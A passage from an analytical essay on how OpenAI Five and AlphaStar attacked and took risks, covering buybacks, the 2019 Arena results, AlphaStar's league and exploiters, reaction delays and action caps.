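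Twice in this game, the agent's heroes left a tower they were attacking when OG's heroes approached. The first time, two heroes had begun the attack, and the agent's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute after they left. The second time, all five heroes were attacking. A few OG heroes came to save the tower just before it fell, and most of the agent's heroes left to chase them.

The second game was much shorter and looked more like the early style. OpenAI Five began taking barracks, the buildings that guard the base, at 17 minutes, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. OG conceded at 20:51.

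JerAx thought the agent was strongest between minutes 5 and 15, when it took towers and left OG little room to respond. The pressure made it hard for the players to agree on a plan. When the agent attacked, they sometimes assumed it knew something they didn't, and realised later that the attack "maybe wasn't that smart". He believed OG would have had a very good chance of winning if they had got past minute 20. The earlier matches give some reason for doubt, since nine of the agent's ten wins over Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance had lasted longer than that. However, the record doesn't show whether those teams were still level at minute 20, the condition his teammate N0tail had set.

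### Buying back early

The agent's use of buyback surprised people most. Buyback lets a dead hero pay gold to return immediately and start earning gold and experience again sooner, but it leaves less gold for items, and the hero cannot buy back again until a timer runs out.

Until December 2018, a script decided when OpenAI Five's heroes bought back. Berner and colleagues then gave the decision to the network, so the early buybacks against OG were learned behaviour. When they first made the switch all at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had. The agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its overall skill fell sharply. They then introduced the change gradually, slowly raising the share of training games that used it from zero and going back a step whenever the agent's rating dropped.

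Dotabuff (2019), a statistics site for Dota 2, analysed the buybacks in those games. From about level nine, the agent immediately bought back most of the heroes it lost, often sending them to heal and then to farm. Dotabuff described this as usually a sign of "tilt" in a human player, meaning that frustration is impairing their decisions, but judged that it worked for OpenAI Five. The agent had spread its gold evenly, so no single hero's buyback cost much, and most of its heroes could quickly clear groups of creeps after returning. The agent kept its lead in experience and could always fight as a team.

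Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had seen the same thing in test games. "The bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose," he wrote during the match, adding that it was hard to know whether this would happen again. Eloti Designs' *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* reproduces the post and concludes that the early buybacks paid off in the first game. Player.One reports that Brockman linked the buybacks to the agent's general preference for short-term gains.

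The shaped reward may have contributed to that preference. A hero earned reward for gaining gold but lost none for spending it, so the agent could learn the drawbacks of a buyback only later, when its heroes had weaker equipment or could not buy back again.

Irpan was less sure that people should copy the agent. He thought early buybacks might have some value, but also that the agent might simply be playing strangely and winning anyway. Two victories don't show whether early buybacks helped, because OpenAI Five could have wasted gold and still won through better fighting. A direct test would compare agents that differ only in whether buyback is learned or scripted. The developers' rating chart doesn't isolate that difference, because they made a major upgrade to the game version at about the same time as the buyback change. They also rated the older agents in the final version of the game,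 which put those agents at a disadvantage.

### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena, to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it. According to Berner and colleagues, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and the agent won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games.

The 99.4% win rate counts abandoned games as wins. Human teams abandoned 3,140 games, some immediately after choosing their heroes. Without these games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. Most of the abandoned games were probably real defeats, since people often quit when they are losing.

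Both figures are averages over teams of very different strength. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came only after 459 games. The 115 players who beat the agent were mostly very strong. Their average matchmaking rating was 6,500, well above the rating of about 5,000 that OpenAI placed at about the 95th percentile.

The first winners were Alpha Red, a Thai professional team. ONE Esports reports that they won in 45 minutes with 34 kills to 24, and that some people accused them of cheating. If the result was fair, a good team could beat OpenAI Five in a game with plenty of fighting.

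The most successful team won ten games, almost a quarter of all human wins, by avoiding fights. According to ONE Esports, the players split-pushed, attacking in separate lanes and staying away from the agent's grouped heroes. They also cut creeps, killing the agent's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps with them, so this protected the base even when the agent's heroes arrived as a group.

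The team also used invisible heroes to escape ambushes and attack buildings. OpenAI Five handled invisibility poorly and was slow to defend its ancient. Once the ancient was exposed, the humans could destroy it quickly with items bought for damaging buildings.

WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event. Everyone therefore faced the same version, and a team could repeat a successful plan without the agent adapting to it.

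The ten-win team's strategy exploited OpenAI Five's aggression by using the parts of the map that a team leaves open when it gathers its heroes to attack. ONE Esports does not describe the team luring OpenAI Five into bad fights or punishing it for attacking with wounded heroes. OpenAI Five's poor defence and trouble with invisible heroes, which are separate from its aggression, also helped the humans.

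### Good judgement or an unfamiliar style?

The case that OpenAI Five attacked with good judgement rests on its results and on signs that it chose its fights. It won all twelve of its listed matches against professional teams from October 2018 onwards, and more than 99% of the Arena teams never beat it. If it had attacked recklessly, some of those opponents should have been able to wait for a bad attack and punish it. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against game bots with hand-written rules. JerAx thought the agent understood which fights favoured it, and that OG had sometimes been too confident that they could outplay it.

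The same interview supports the other view, that people had not yet learned how to respond. JerAx said that OG should not even have considered fighting when the agent grouped all five heroes, and that against a stronger human team they would have split up and taken other parts of the map. The ten-win team did that, and exploited much the same weakness that Berner and colleagues describe in the early agent, which fell behind when its opponents refused to fight.

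The weakness may have persisted because OpenAI Five trained through self-play, against opponents that also tended to fight in groups. If those opponents rarely stayed split up for a whole game, the agent had little practice against that strategy. Its 99.9% win rate against the version from The International doesn't rule this out, since that version had also learned through self-play.

These two views are compatible, because an agent can judge accurately whether it will win a fight and still respond badly when its opponents avoid fighting. There is fairly good evidence that the final agent judged fights accurately, especially in the middle of the game. The evidence that it responded badly to opponents who avoided fights is mainly one team's ten wins, and the published accounts don't say how many games that team lost.

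OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought his team would learn quickly. In a post-match interview that Irpan quotes, he said OG would surely win at least one of five more games and would win "very very reliably" if they could play 50. He believed the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled what each side could see of the map. But OpenAI was already retiring the agent from competition, and OG had no chance to test his prediction apart from the four days of the Arena.

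## How AlphaStar attacked, and which risky strategies survived training

OpenAI Five trained mostly against opponents that fought the way it did, which may be why one human team could beat it repeatedly by refusing to fight. AlphaStar's agents trained in a league with more varied opponents, including some that rushed.

### The games against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar against professionals in two secret five-game matches. AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. TLO normally played Zerg but had to play Protoss, while MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind showed the games in January 2019.

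Both players faced a different agent in every game. DeepMind drew the agents from the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. A player who found a weakness in one game therefore might not face it in the next.

PCGamesN reported that, against TLO, AlphaStar repeatedly attacked up ramps and didn't wall off its own base early. Both habits look reckless, because units climbing a ramp arrive a few at a time and have trouble seeing the defenders above them, and a base without a wall is easier to rush. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, also lists attacks on high ground among the decisions that professionals would question. Another was building very many Disruptors, units whose explosive shots hurt both sides, and AlphaStar damaged its own army with them.

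The Disruptors probably came from a reward for building them. Some of the January agents had extra objectives, and Vinyals said afterwards that one received a reward of 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor. An agent trained this way would build Disruptors even if another unit gave it a slightly better chance of winning.

### Stalkers against Immortals

In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar relied on Stalkers, one of the first fighting units a Protoss player can build. Stalkers shoot from a distance and can learn to "blink", or jump a short distance instantly. MaNa built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. By conventional standards, AlphaStar had the wrong army, and its position would get worse as MaNa added more Immortals.

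AlphaStar attacked before that could happen. It split its Stalkers into three groups, which repeatedly struck MaNa's army from several sides at once and withdrew. According to Irpan (2019), these raids gradually killed all the Immortals, which decided the game.

AlphaStar risked losing part of its army if MaNa trapped one of the groups, and it had nothing better to replace those units with. Blinking made this less likely, because a Stalker in danger could jump away while the others kept shooting. Synced (2019) describes a game in which the two sides had almost equal resources until AlphaStar pulled ahead through better control of its units.

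The same plan would have been much riskier for a human player. Irpan thought that relying so heavily on Stalkers might work only with superhuman control, and AlphaStar could act in very fast bursts in these games. Because an attack's risk depends on who carries it out, the choice of Stalkers alone does not show that AlphaStar was willing to take big risks.

MaNa also thought that unit control had decided the matches. He said afterwards that AlphaStar had won whenever the armies were about the same size. During the first games he saw many buildings that produce basic soldiers and little sign of advanced units, so he expected a deadly attack at any moment. He spent too much on defence and neglected his economy. He realised only later that AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on.

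AlphaStar also built more workers than people usually do. A base needs 16 workers to mine its minerals at full efficiency, and each one beyond that adds less. Irpan points out that the extra workers delayed AlphaStar's second base but made it less vulnerable to raids, since it could lose several and still mine at nearly the full rate. An agent that relied entirely on an early attack would have had little use for the extra workers.

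### A riskier opening

AlphaStar took more risk in the fifth game against MaNa. It built some of its military buildings near MaNa's base instead of its own, a tactic players call a proxy. New units then have only a short way to walk, but the opponent may find and destroy the buildings before they have produced enough units to be worth building.

One viewer who studied the replay thought a decoy had helped. AlphaStar placed a pylon, a cheap building that powers others, in plain view, and MaNa used two units to destroy it. Meanwhile, AlphaStar built more pylons nearby, along with batteries that restore the shields of nearby units. It later added a building that produces aircraft, and a fighter from it stopped MaNa from using his flying transport. It's unclear from the replay whether the agent had learned to use pylons as decoys or had put this one in a lucky place. At the end of training, AlphaStar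 was still using an opening that depended heavily on surprise.

### How MaNa won the last game

On 24 January 2019, MaNa played one more game, this time live, against a prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days.

A commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* who had watched the replay thought AlphaStar's early raids had nearly won it the game, because they left it with a much higher income and a larger army.

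MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and threatened AlphaStar's main base. AlphaStar brought its whole army home to defend. When the transport flew off, the army set out again, and MaNa brought the transport back. A single Phoenix, a fighter aircraft, could have shot it down. AlphaStar instead sent three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units, as a reader pointed out in a comment under *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. It also didn't leave a few Stalkers at home as guards.

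While AlphaStar's army walked back and forth, MaNa built more Immortals. He had scouted carefully and knew he was facing mostly Stalkers. By the time he attacked, his army was too strong for the Stalkers. He had also borrowed AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, and said it had worked well.

AlphaStar had the larger army for a while in this game but didn't use it, because it kept pulling back to deal with a small threat at home. It did not lose by attacking recklessly. TLO noticed the same weakness in other games, where the agents often withdrew a large part of their army to deal with a minor raid. MaNa's main criticism was that AlphaStar stubbornly kept building basic units. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said it was hard to tell whether the camera, the shorter training or something else had caused the defeat.

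### Early rushes and their decline

The agents that played TLO and MaNa came from a league that had begun with much riskier play. DeepMind reported in January 2019 that early agents favoured "cheesy" strategies, the players' term for surprise attacks that tend to fail against a prepared opponent. Its examples are rushes with Photon Cannons and with Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that can kill freely until the defender builds something to reveal them. DeepMind says agents stopped using these strategies as training went on. Later agents built stronger economies or used raids to damage the opponent's.

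DeepMind did not publish a count of rushes. It published a chart of the units that agents built at each stage of training, but the chart doesn't show when the agents attacked, and Photon Cannons are buildings rather than units. "Discarded" may also be too strong for surprise attacks in general, since MaNa's fifth game included a proxy.

Rushes probably did well at first because they are easier to learn than the defence against them. An attacker can repeat one short plan in every game, while a defender has to scout, recognise the plan and respond in time. The agents started out imitating human play and were far weaker then than the professionals they later beat. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that simple reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on the strategies that are easiest to improve and to abandon others that need more practice.

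Human data seems to have curbed the tendency to attack early. Vinyals said in January 2019 that starting from human games was the only way his team had found to stop agents from being drawn to early attacks, such as sending all their workers to fight. AlphaStar could copy rushes from the replays, but it also learned enough from them about longer games to have an alternative.

Once most agents could defend against a rush, rushing became less profitable. It would not have disappeared altogether, though, as a simple example shows. Suppose that:

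- a rush beats a greedy opening, which puts everything into the economy, 80% of the time;
- a solid opening, which includes some early defence, beats the rush 70% of the time;
- the greedy opening beats the solid one 60% of the time.

The hardest mixture to exploit uses the solid opening in half of all games, the greedy one in a third and the rush in a sixth. Against this mixture, each opening wins exactly half the time. If everyone stopped rushing, the greedy opening would become the best choice, and rushing would soon become effective again. DeepMind chose its agents for TLO and MaNa from this kind of mixture, so an occasional surprise attack in the ten games is compatible with a general move away from rushing.

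### Exploiters

The league that produced the Grandmaster agents in 2019 used exploiters to find such attacks. DeepMind compares an exploiter to a training partner who tries to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat everyone.

Each of the three main exploiters trained against the main agents. If it was winning less than 20% of its games, it practised against earlier copies of those agents first. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or had trained for a set number of steps, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league. The system then reset the exploiter to an imitator of human play and restarted its training.

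This arrangement suits one-off attacks. If the main agents fail to scout for a cannon rush, an exploiter can pass the 70% mark by learning only that rush, even though a prepared opponent would beat it easily.

The six league exploiters were trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. Each had a 25% chance of starting again whenever the system saved a copy of it. No main exploiter trained against them, so they were under less pressure to fix their own weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters moved quickly from one combination of units to another, while the main agents changed theirs more slowly.

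Main agents were never reset. A frozen exploiter remained a possible opponent for the rest of their training, so they had to learn to defend against its attack while still being able to beat their other opponents.

### How the choice of opponents discouraged gambles

Main agents played half of their games against frozen opponents, selected with weight (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent. Vinyals and colleagues call this rule prioritised fictitious self-play.

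For example, an agent might have three possible opponents, which it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the agent plays about 1% of these games against the first opponent, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

Now suppose the agent could adopt a risky opening that changes its chances of winning to 98%, 68% and 10%. This raises its average over the three opponents but lowers its chance in its worst match-up. The table gives the agent's win rate in training for different values of *p*, with the opponents' shares held at their values from before the change.

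| *p* | Share of games against each opponent | Win rate now | Win rate with the risky opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53.3% | 58.7% |
| 1 | 7%, 36%, 57% | 35.7% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 1%, 28%, 71% | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| 4 | 0.02%, 13%, 87% | 24.0% | 17.7% |

With *p* = 0, the agent meets all opponents equally often, and training encourages the risky opening. Training still encourages it with *p* = 1 but discourages it with *p* = 2. At *p* = 2, adopting the opening would raise the third opponent's share of games from 71% to 89%, and the agent would spend most of its games being punished for it. As *p* grows, only the worst match-up counts, so Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as approximately maximising the minimum win rate, whereas choosing opponents evenly maximises the average.

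The weighting also keeps the agent training often against a rare but effective attack, even in a large league. Suppose there are 900 frozen opponents, and the agent has a 90% chance of beating 899 of them individually but only a 10% chance of beating the other, an exploiter. If the agent met them all equally often, it would face the exploiter in about 0.1% of these games. With *p* = 2, it would do so in 8%.

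Some gambles do well under this rule. Suppose another risky opening changed the chances of winning from 90%, 50% and 20% to 75%, 45% and 35%. The plain average would fall from 53.3% to 51.7%, but with *p* = 2 the win rate in training would rise from 29.1% to 38.2%. The league therefore penalised plans that failed badly against some opponent, rather than risk itself, and it could reward a gamble that helped in a match-up the agent usually lost.

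A main agent's other games weakened the effect. It played 35% of its games against current agents, whatever its results. When it was struggling, it met frozen opponents according to *x*(1 − *x*) instead. In the example, this rule gives half the games to the opponent the agent beats 50% of the time and only 32% to the hardest one. The rule keeps a weak agent from losing almost every game and learning little.

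### Whether the agents became more robust

Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 strategies that weren't part of the league. They had trained a separate agent to follow each one, and the list included a cannon rush and an early attack with flying units. The main agents beat more of these strategies as training went on. (The caption of the published chart has this the wrong way round, but the chart's axis and the main text agree.)

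This is the most direct evidence that the league prepared its agents for rushes they had not practised against. But a strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games, so an agent that lost to the cannon rush 45% of the time would still have passed. The published results also don't show how the agents did against the cannon rush specifically.

The main exploiters became less successful over time, which also suggests that one-off attacks that worked against the main agents were getting harder to find.

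Vinyals and colleagues also tested what exploiters contributed, using the same small setting and rating scale as their experiment with human data. The last column measures how well a whole league can exploit other leagues without being exploited itself.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Strength of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
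| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Exploiters added 284 points to the main agents' rating, compared with 140 from conditioning the agent on strategies taken from human games. The league as a whole gained even more, as one would expect if exploiters contribute unusual attacks and main agents learn to stop them. But the experiment measured strength rather than risk, so it doesn't show whether the main agents trained with exploiters attacked later or gambled less.

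The evidence for the weighting rule is more mixed. In the same small setting, Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Agents that met all past versions equally often had a rating of 1,143 and a lowest win rate of 69%. With the weighting, the rating rose to 1,273, but the lowest win rate rose only to 70%. Plain self-play produced a much higher rating, 1,519, but a lowest win rate of only 46%. Combining self-play with the weighting produced a rating of 1,540 and a lowest win rate of 71%.

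Playing against old versions improved worst-case performance far more than favouring the hard ones did. That may be because this test had no exploiters, and favouring hard opponents matters most when a few are much more dangerous than the rest.

The full league did contain many such opponents. Among its Protoss agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents. In each cycle, every agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. Part of the difference is that there were more exploiters than main agents. If exploiters made up three-quarters of the frozen agents, as they did of the agents in training, groups of three with an exploiter would outnumber groups without one by 63 to 1, but the actual ratio of cycles was about 15,000 to 1. Exploiters mostly found plans that beat some opponents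 and lost badly to others, while newer main agents generally beat older ones.

### Results and style on Battle.net

The final agents played 30 games with each race on Battle.net, the official online service, where the matchmaking system chose their opponents. The ratings below use Battle.net's scale.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins against Protoss | Wins against Terran | Wins against Zerg |
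|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

AlphaStar won 61 of the 90 games. The Protoss agent was close to the level of TLO, whose rating averaged 6,336 over 200 recent matches. AlphaStar played too few games in each match-up to show which opponents were hardest for it.

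Professional players described the final AlphaStar as unusual more than aggressive. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said it had the speed of the best professionals but a style of its own. TLO told DeepMind that it "knows exactly when to engage or disengage with its opponent", but he helped develop the system and was an author of the paper, so his opinion is not independent. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

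The reader who criticised the Oracles in MaNa's live game also wrote that the Battle.net agents scouted little, rarely changed their army in response to the opponent, and sometimes became confused in ways a person would not. These are one observer's impressions. Vinyals and colleagues published the replays of the Battle.net games, but their paper doesn't report how early AlphaStar attacked or how often its attacks failed.

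The biggest gap in the Battle.net evidence is that opponents had little chance to learn from repeated games against AlphaStar. It played under anonymous names, and in the final test DeepMind spread its games over several accounts to make it harder to identify. An earlier test had ended early because AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that tests under these conditions don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

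This matters especially for risky strategies, because a surprise attack works best the first time. The league trained AlphaStar to withstand the opponents that were worst for it, but the Battle.net rating measures its average success against people who mostly didn't know they were playing AlphaStar. OpenAI's Arena came closer to testing the worst case, because teams could play the same agent repeatedly, and one team found a plan that won ten games. MaNa's use of a Warp Prism against the January prototype was a promising plan of that kind, but he had only one game to try it.

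## How quickly the agents could react

An attack is less risky for a player who can break it off in time, as AlphaStar did when it raided MaNa's army with Stalkers. How quickly an agent can break off an attack depends on how often it receives new information and how long its response takes to reach the game.

### OpenAI Five's delay, frame by frame

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, so each frame lasts 33 milliseconds (ms). OpenAI Five received an observation every fourth frame, or every 133 ms. While the network chose an action, the game ran for another four frames, so the action arrived one step late. Berner and colleagues give the total delay as 5 to 8 frames.

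Suppose an observation covers frames 1 to 4. The network chooses its action during frames 5 to 8, and the game carries it out at frame 9. If an enemy hero steps into view at frame 4, the agent responds 5 frames (167 ms) later. If the enemy appears at frame 1, the response takes 8 frames (267 ms). The four possible delays are equally likely, so the average is 6.5 frames (217 ms).

Berner and colleagues used every fourth frame partly to bring the agent's reactions closer to human speed and partly to make the game run faster. The extra step adds 133 ms, and the only reason they give for it is that it let the game and the network run at the same time.

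The four-frame step also limited each hero to 7.5 decisions a second, or 450 a minute. OpenAI said the June 2018 version averaged 150 to 170 actions a minute, about a third of that limit.

The agent made decisions only every 133 ms, but it could choose the exact frame within a step at which to act. Berner and colleagues found that it did not learn to use this option and that acting at the start of each step worked better, although OpenAI had called such precise timing "trivial" for the agent in June 2018. Exact-frame timing therefore doesn't explain its success in fights.

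### From 80 to 200 milliseconds

The June 2018 agent was much faster. OpenAI gave its average reaction time as 80 ms and acknowledged that this was faster than people. Brockman explained the figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). On average, the agent saw an event 1.5 frames after it happened and could respond one frame later. The total delay averaged 2.5 frames, or about 83 ms, and ranged from 33 to 133 ms. OpenAI's earlier agent for one-against-one games averaged 67 ms.

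Before the match against the casters in August 2018, OpenAI raised OpenAI Five's reaction time to 200 ms, which it described as much closer to human level. The Register reported later that month that OpenAI did this to give human players a chance.

The final average of 6.5 frames is exactly one four-frame step longer than the June figure. OpenAI may therefore have slowed the agent in 2018 by making each action wait for the next observation, though no published account confirms this. Berner and colleagues later justified the same arrangement on the grounds that it required less computation. If OpenAI did this in 2018, the change made the agent fairer and also reduced the computation it needed.

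OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the slower reactions changed the agent's play, and its explanation was that the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. This was an informal observation, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same agent at 80 and 200 ms.

The match results can't replace that comparison. OpenAI Five beat the casters two games to one with the slower reactions, but it had also improved in other ways. OpenAI reported that the August agent had been training since 9 June, through six major revisions, and had used about three times as much computing power as the June version. The extra training could have more than made up for any strength the agent lost to slower reactions.

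The August match shows that the early attacks did not depend on 80 ms reactions. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the caster Merlini said his team hadn't expected the agent to "dive" (chase enemies into the area their towers defend) so much. It dived him as soon as the first creeps met, which he said was unusual in normal play.

### AlphaStar's two delays

AlphaStar had a processing delay and a second delay that it chose itself. Vinyals and colleagues report that in live games, about 110 ms passed between an observation and the resulting action. A diagram in their paper splits this into 80 ms and 30 ms of processing. AlphaStar trained without this processing delay but had to play people with it. OpenAI Five trained with its delay in place.

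With each action, AlphaStar also chose when to observe the game next. It waited 370 ms on average, and sometimes several seconds. It could not respond to unexpected events until the wait ended.

If AlphaStar always waited 370 ms between observations, its average reaction time would be 295 ms. An event at a random moment would fall halfway through a wait on average, so the agent would see it 185 ms later and respond after another 110 ms. Reaction times would range from 110 ms to a maximum of 480 ms, which is the full wait plus the 110 ms delay.

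The diagram gives the requested wait as about 200 ms instead of 370 ms. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps 200 ms was a typical wait and a few long ones raised the average. For example, if nine waits in ten lasted 200 ms and the tenth lasted 1,900 ms, the average would be 370 ms.

Long waits have a disproportionate effect on the average reaction time, because an event is more likely to happen during a long wait than a short one. In this example, the 1,900 ms waits take up just over half of the playing time. The average reaction to an event at a random moment would be about 650 ms, compared with 295 ms if all waits were equal. The published average wait of 370 ms is therefore not enough to work out how quickly AlphaStar reacted.

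AlphaStar could also look more often when it expected something to happen. If it asked to look again after a single game step (45 ms), and live play allowed it, it could respond within 110 to 155 ms. This would help an attacker in particular, because the side that starts a fight knows when to pay attention, while the defender may be in the middle of a long wait. The paper charts the lengths of the waits but doesn't separate fights from quieter moments, so it's unclear whether AlphaStar shortened its waits for fights. OpenAI Five couldn't choose when to look, and its delay was the same in every situation.

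### Comparison with people

OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 ms was one frame shorter than the 250 ms that Berner and colleagues give for a typical person. Three of its four possible reaction times were also below 250 ms.

The human figure of 250 ms is a weak basis for judging fairness. It comes from a study of first-year medical students, and Berner and colleagues say they found little reliable data on professional Dota 2 players. They think it probably underestimates human reaction time in the game. A simple reaction test requires only a known response to a known signal, while a player in a fight has to recognise what has happened, choose among several responses and often move the mouse to a target. But professionals may be faster than students because of their practice.

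Spectators disagreed about how fair OpenAI Five's reactions looked. In a forum thread that the writer gwern started in August 2018, one commenter thought it was obvious from the play that the agent was reacting faster than 200 ms. Another accepted the 200 ms figure but still found some of the responses superhuman. By the match against OG in April 2019, Irpan thought the reactions looked more believable, like those of a person with very good control.

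Irpan guessed that OpenAI had put a fixed delay between choosing an action and carrying it out, which is close to what Berner and colleagues describe. He pointed out that such a delay would still let the agent notice things visible for only a fraction of a second. OpenAI Five received a new observation every 133 ms, so it could register something that a person might miss by blinking.

### Why equal averages can still favour a machine

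An average reaction time doesn't show how often a player reacts very late. Suppose a person responds in 180 ms nine times out of ten, but takes 550 ms the tenth time because they were looking elsewhere. Their average is 217 ms, the same as OpenAI Five's. If an enemy's spell takes 300 ms to cast, the person fails to interrupt it one time in ten. OpenAI Five's slowest response takes 267 ms, so it can always act in time.

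The difference grows when a whole team has to respond. If five people each independently have a 10% chance of looking elsewhere, the chance that all five respond promptly is 59%. OpenAI Five's heroes all received new information at the same moment, and none could be looking at another part of the map.

The agents also took in much more at once than people do. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom gwern quotes, described the agent as having "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing". It didn't have to click to find information, and according to The Register it could calculate the exact range of an attack, which people have to estimate by eye.

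OpenAI Five could select a unit as the target of an action directly, while a person has to move a pointer to it. Reaction tests with a single button don't include the time this movement takes, although a professional can shorten it by keeping the pointer close to the likely target.

Sharing information made it easier for the five heroes to act together. Irpan (2018) pointed out that each hero's network could infer what its teammates had just done. For example, if a teammate lost mana, the resource that abilities use up, and one of its abilities started to recharge, it had just used that ability. The final network also pooled some of the five copies' observations, so each copy could respond to the few details that only another copy had received. A human team usually has to talk to agree on a target, which takes far longer than 217 ms.

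AlphaStar's attention was more limited, partly because the final version had to move a camera. TLO, who helped develop the system, said that when he did several things at once, the agent didn't always detect all of them. AlphaStar still directly received some information that people have to infer or remember, including enemy units' armour upgrades and the time before a unit could attack again.

### Which attacks become safer

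Quick reactions make it safer to attack an enemy who has a dangerous ability, because the attacker can interrupt the ability. The table shows how often a player could respond within different time limits, assuming that the response works immediately and that the player could not predict the event. The human figures also assume full attention and normally distributed reaction times, with a mean of 250 ms and a standard deviation of 50 ms.

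| Time available | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | OpenAI Five, final version | Attentive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 50% | 0% | Less than 0.1% |
| 150 ms | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 220 ms | 100% | 50% | 27% |
| 250 ms | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 300 ms | 100% | 100% | 84% |

With the longer delay, the agent could therefore no longer interrupt the fastest actions, but it kept a clear advantage over people when it had 200 to 300 ms to respond. Given half a second, an attentive person would nearly always respond in time too, and the agent's remaining advantage would come from never being distracted.

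Some viewers noticed interrupts of this kind. One viewer of OpenAI's August 2018 match wrote that the agent instantly "hexed" enemies who came into view, before a trained person could have taken in what was happening. A hex briefly turns an enemy into a harmless animal, so it can stop an attack before it starts. The thread about the later match links to a discussion that, according to its title, shows that a hex was within the 200 ms response time. A response after 200 ms can easily look instant to a spectator.

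An agent with a fixed reaction delay can still prepare for events it can predict. If an enemy is in view and walking towards a hero, the agent can choose its action before the enemy comes into range. The delay matters most when something happens without warning, such as an ambush.

Reliable reactions also let an attacker retreat later. Suppose a hero loses 300 health per second while it fights near an enemy tower, and a second enemy may appear at any moment. Besides the health it needs to escape, the hero needs enough to survive until its player reacts. The agent, whose longest delay is 267 ms, needs 80 health for this, while the person in the earlier example, who sometimes takes 550 ms, needs 165. The agent can therefore stay in the fight longer at the same risk, so some of its low-health attacks may have been sounder than they looked.

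The caster MoonMeander told PC Gamer that he was about to kill one of the agent's heroes when a courier delivered a healing item, which the hero used at once. He was sure that no person could have done this. But a script controlled the courier, so the network was responsible only for using the item quickly. The humans still killed the hero soon afterwards.

Fast reactions help defenders as well as attackers. In self-play, both teams had the same reaction delay, so an attacker that could interrupt and retreat quickly faced a defender that could do the same. Speed alone therefore did not clearly favor learning to attack over learning to farm. Against people, speed made the attacks OpenAI Five had already learned more likely to succeed, because human defenders usually reacted more slowly and less consistently.

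Reacting quickly also didn't ensure that the agent chose the right response. In the second game against the casters, a human player blocked one of the agent's heroes with a fissure, a temporary wall of rock. PC Gamer reports that the hero stood there instead of trying to escape. Cook saw a similar problem late in the game against paiN Gaming at The International, when the agent used important spells for odd reasons. One hero used a disabling spell on a single small monster, and another used its most important spell with no enemies nearby.

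## How often AlphaStar could act, and whether the cap was fair

A quick reaction helps little in StarCraft II unless the player can follow it with enough orders. Controlling three groups of Stalkers in one battle, as AlphaStar did against MaNa, takes dozens of orders within a few seconds. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's actions using software outside the agent. The cap in the first professional matches was much looser than the later one on Battle.net, and critics thought the looser cap had decided those matches.

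### The first caps

Vinyals described the original limits while answering questions from the public in January 2019. AlphaStar had four caps, each covering a different length of time, and the software ignored any action that exceeded one.

| Window | Cap as a rate | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

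Vinyals said that his team took these values from human statistics and had consulted TLO and Blizzard, the game's developer.

Under these caps, an agent could act at 600 APM for ten seconds. It then had to stop for five seconds and could take only 60 actions in the fifteen seconds after that. It could go faster within a five-second window, which allowed 50 actions. A game step lasts 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step would use all 50 in 2.25 seconds, or about 1,330 APM.

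### A low average and fast fights

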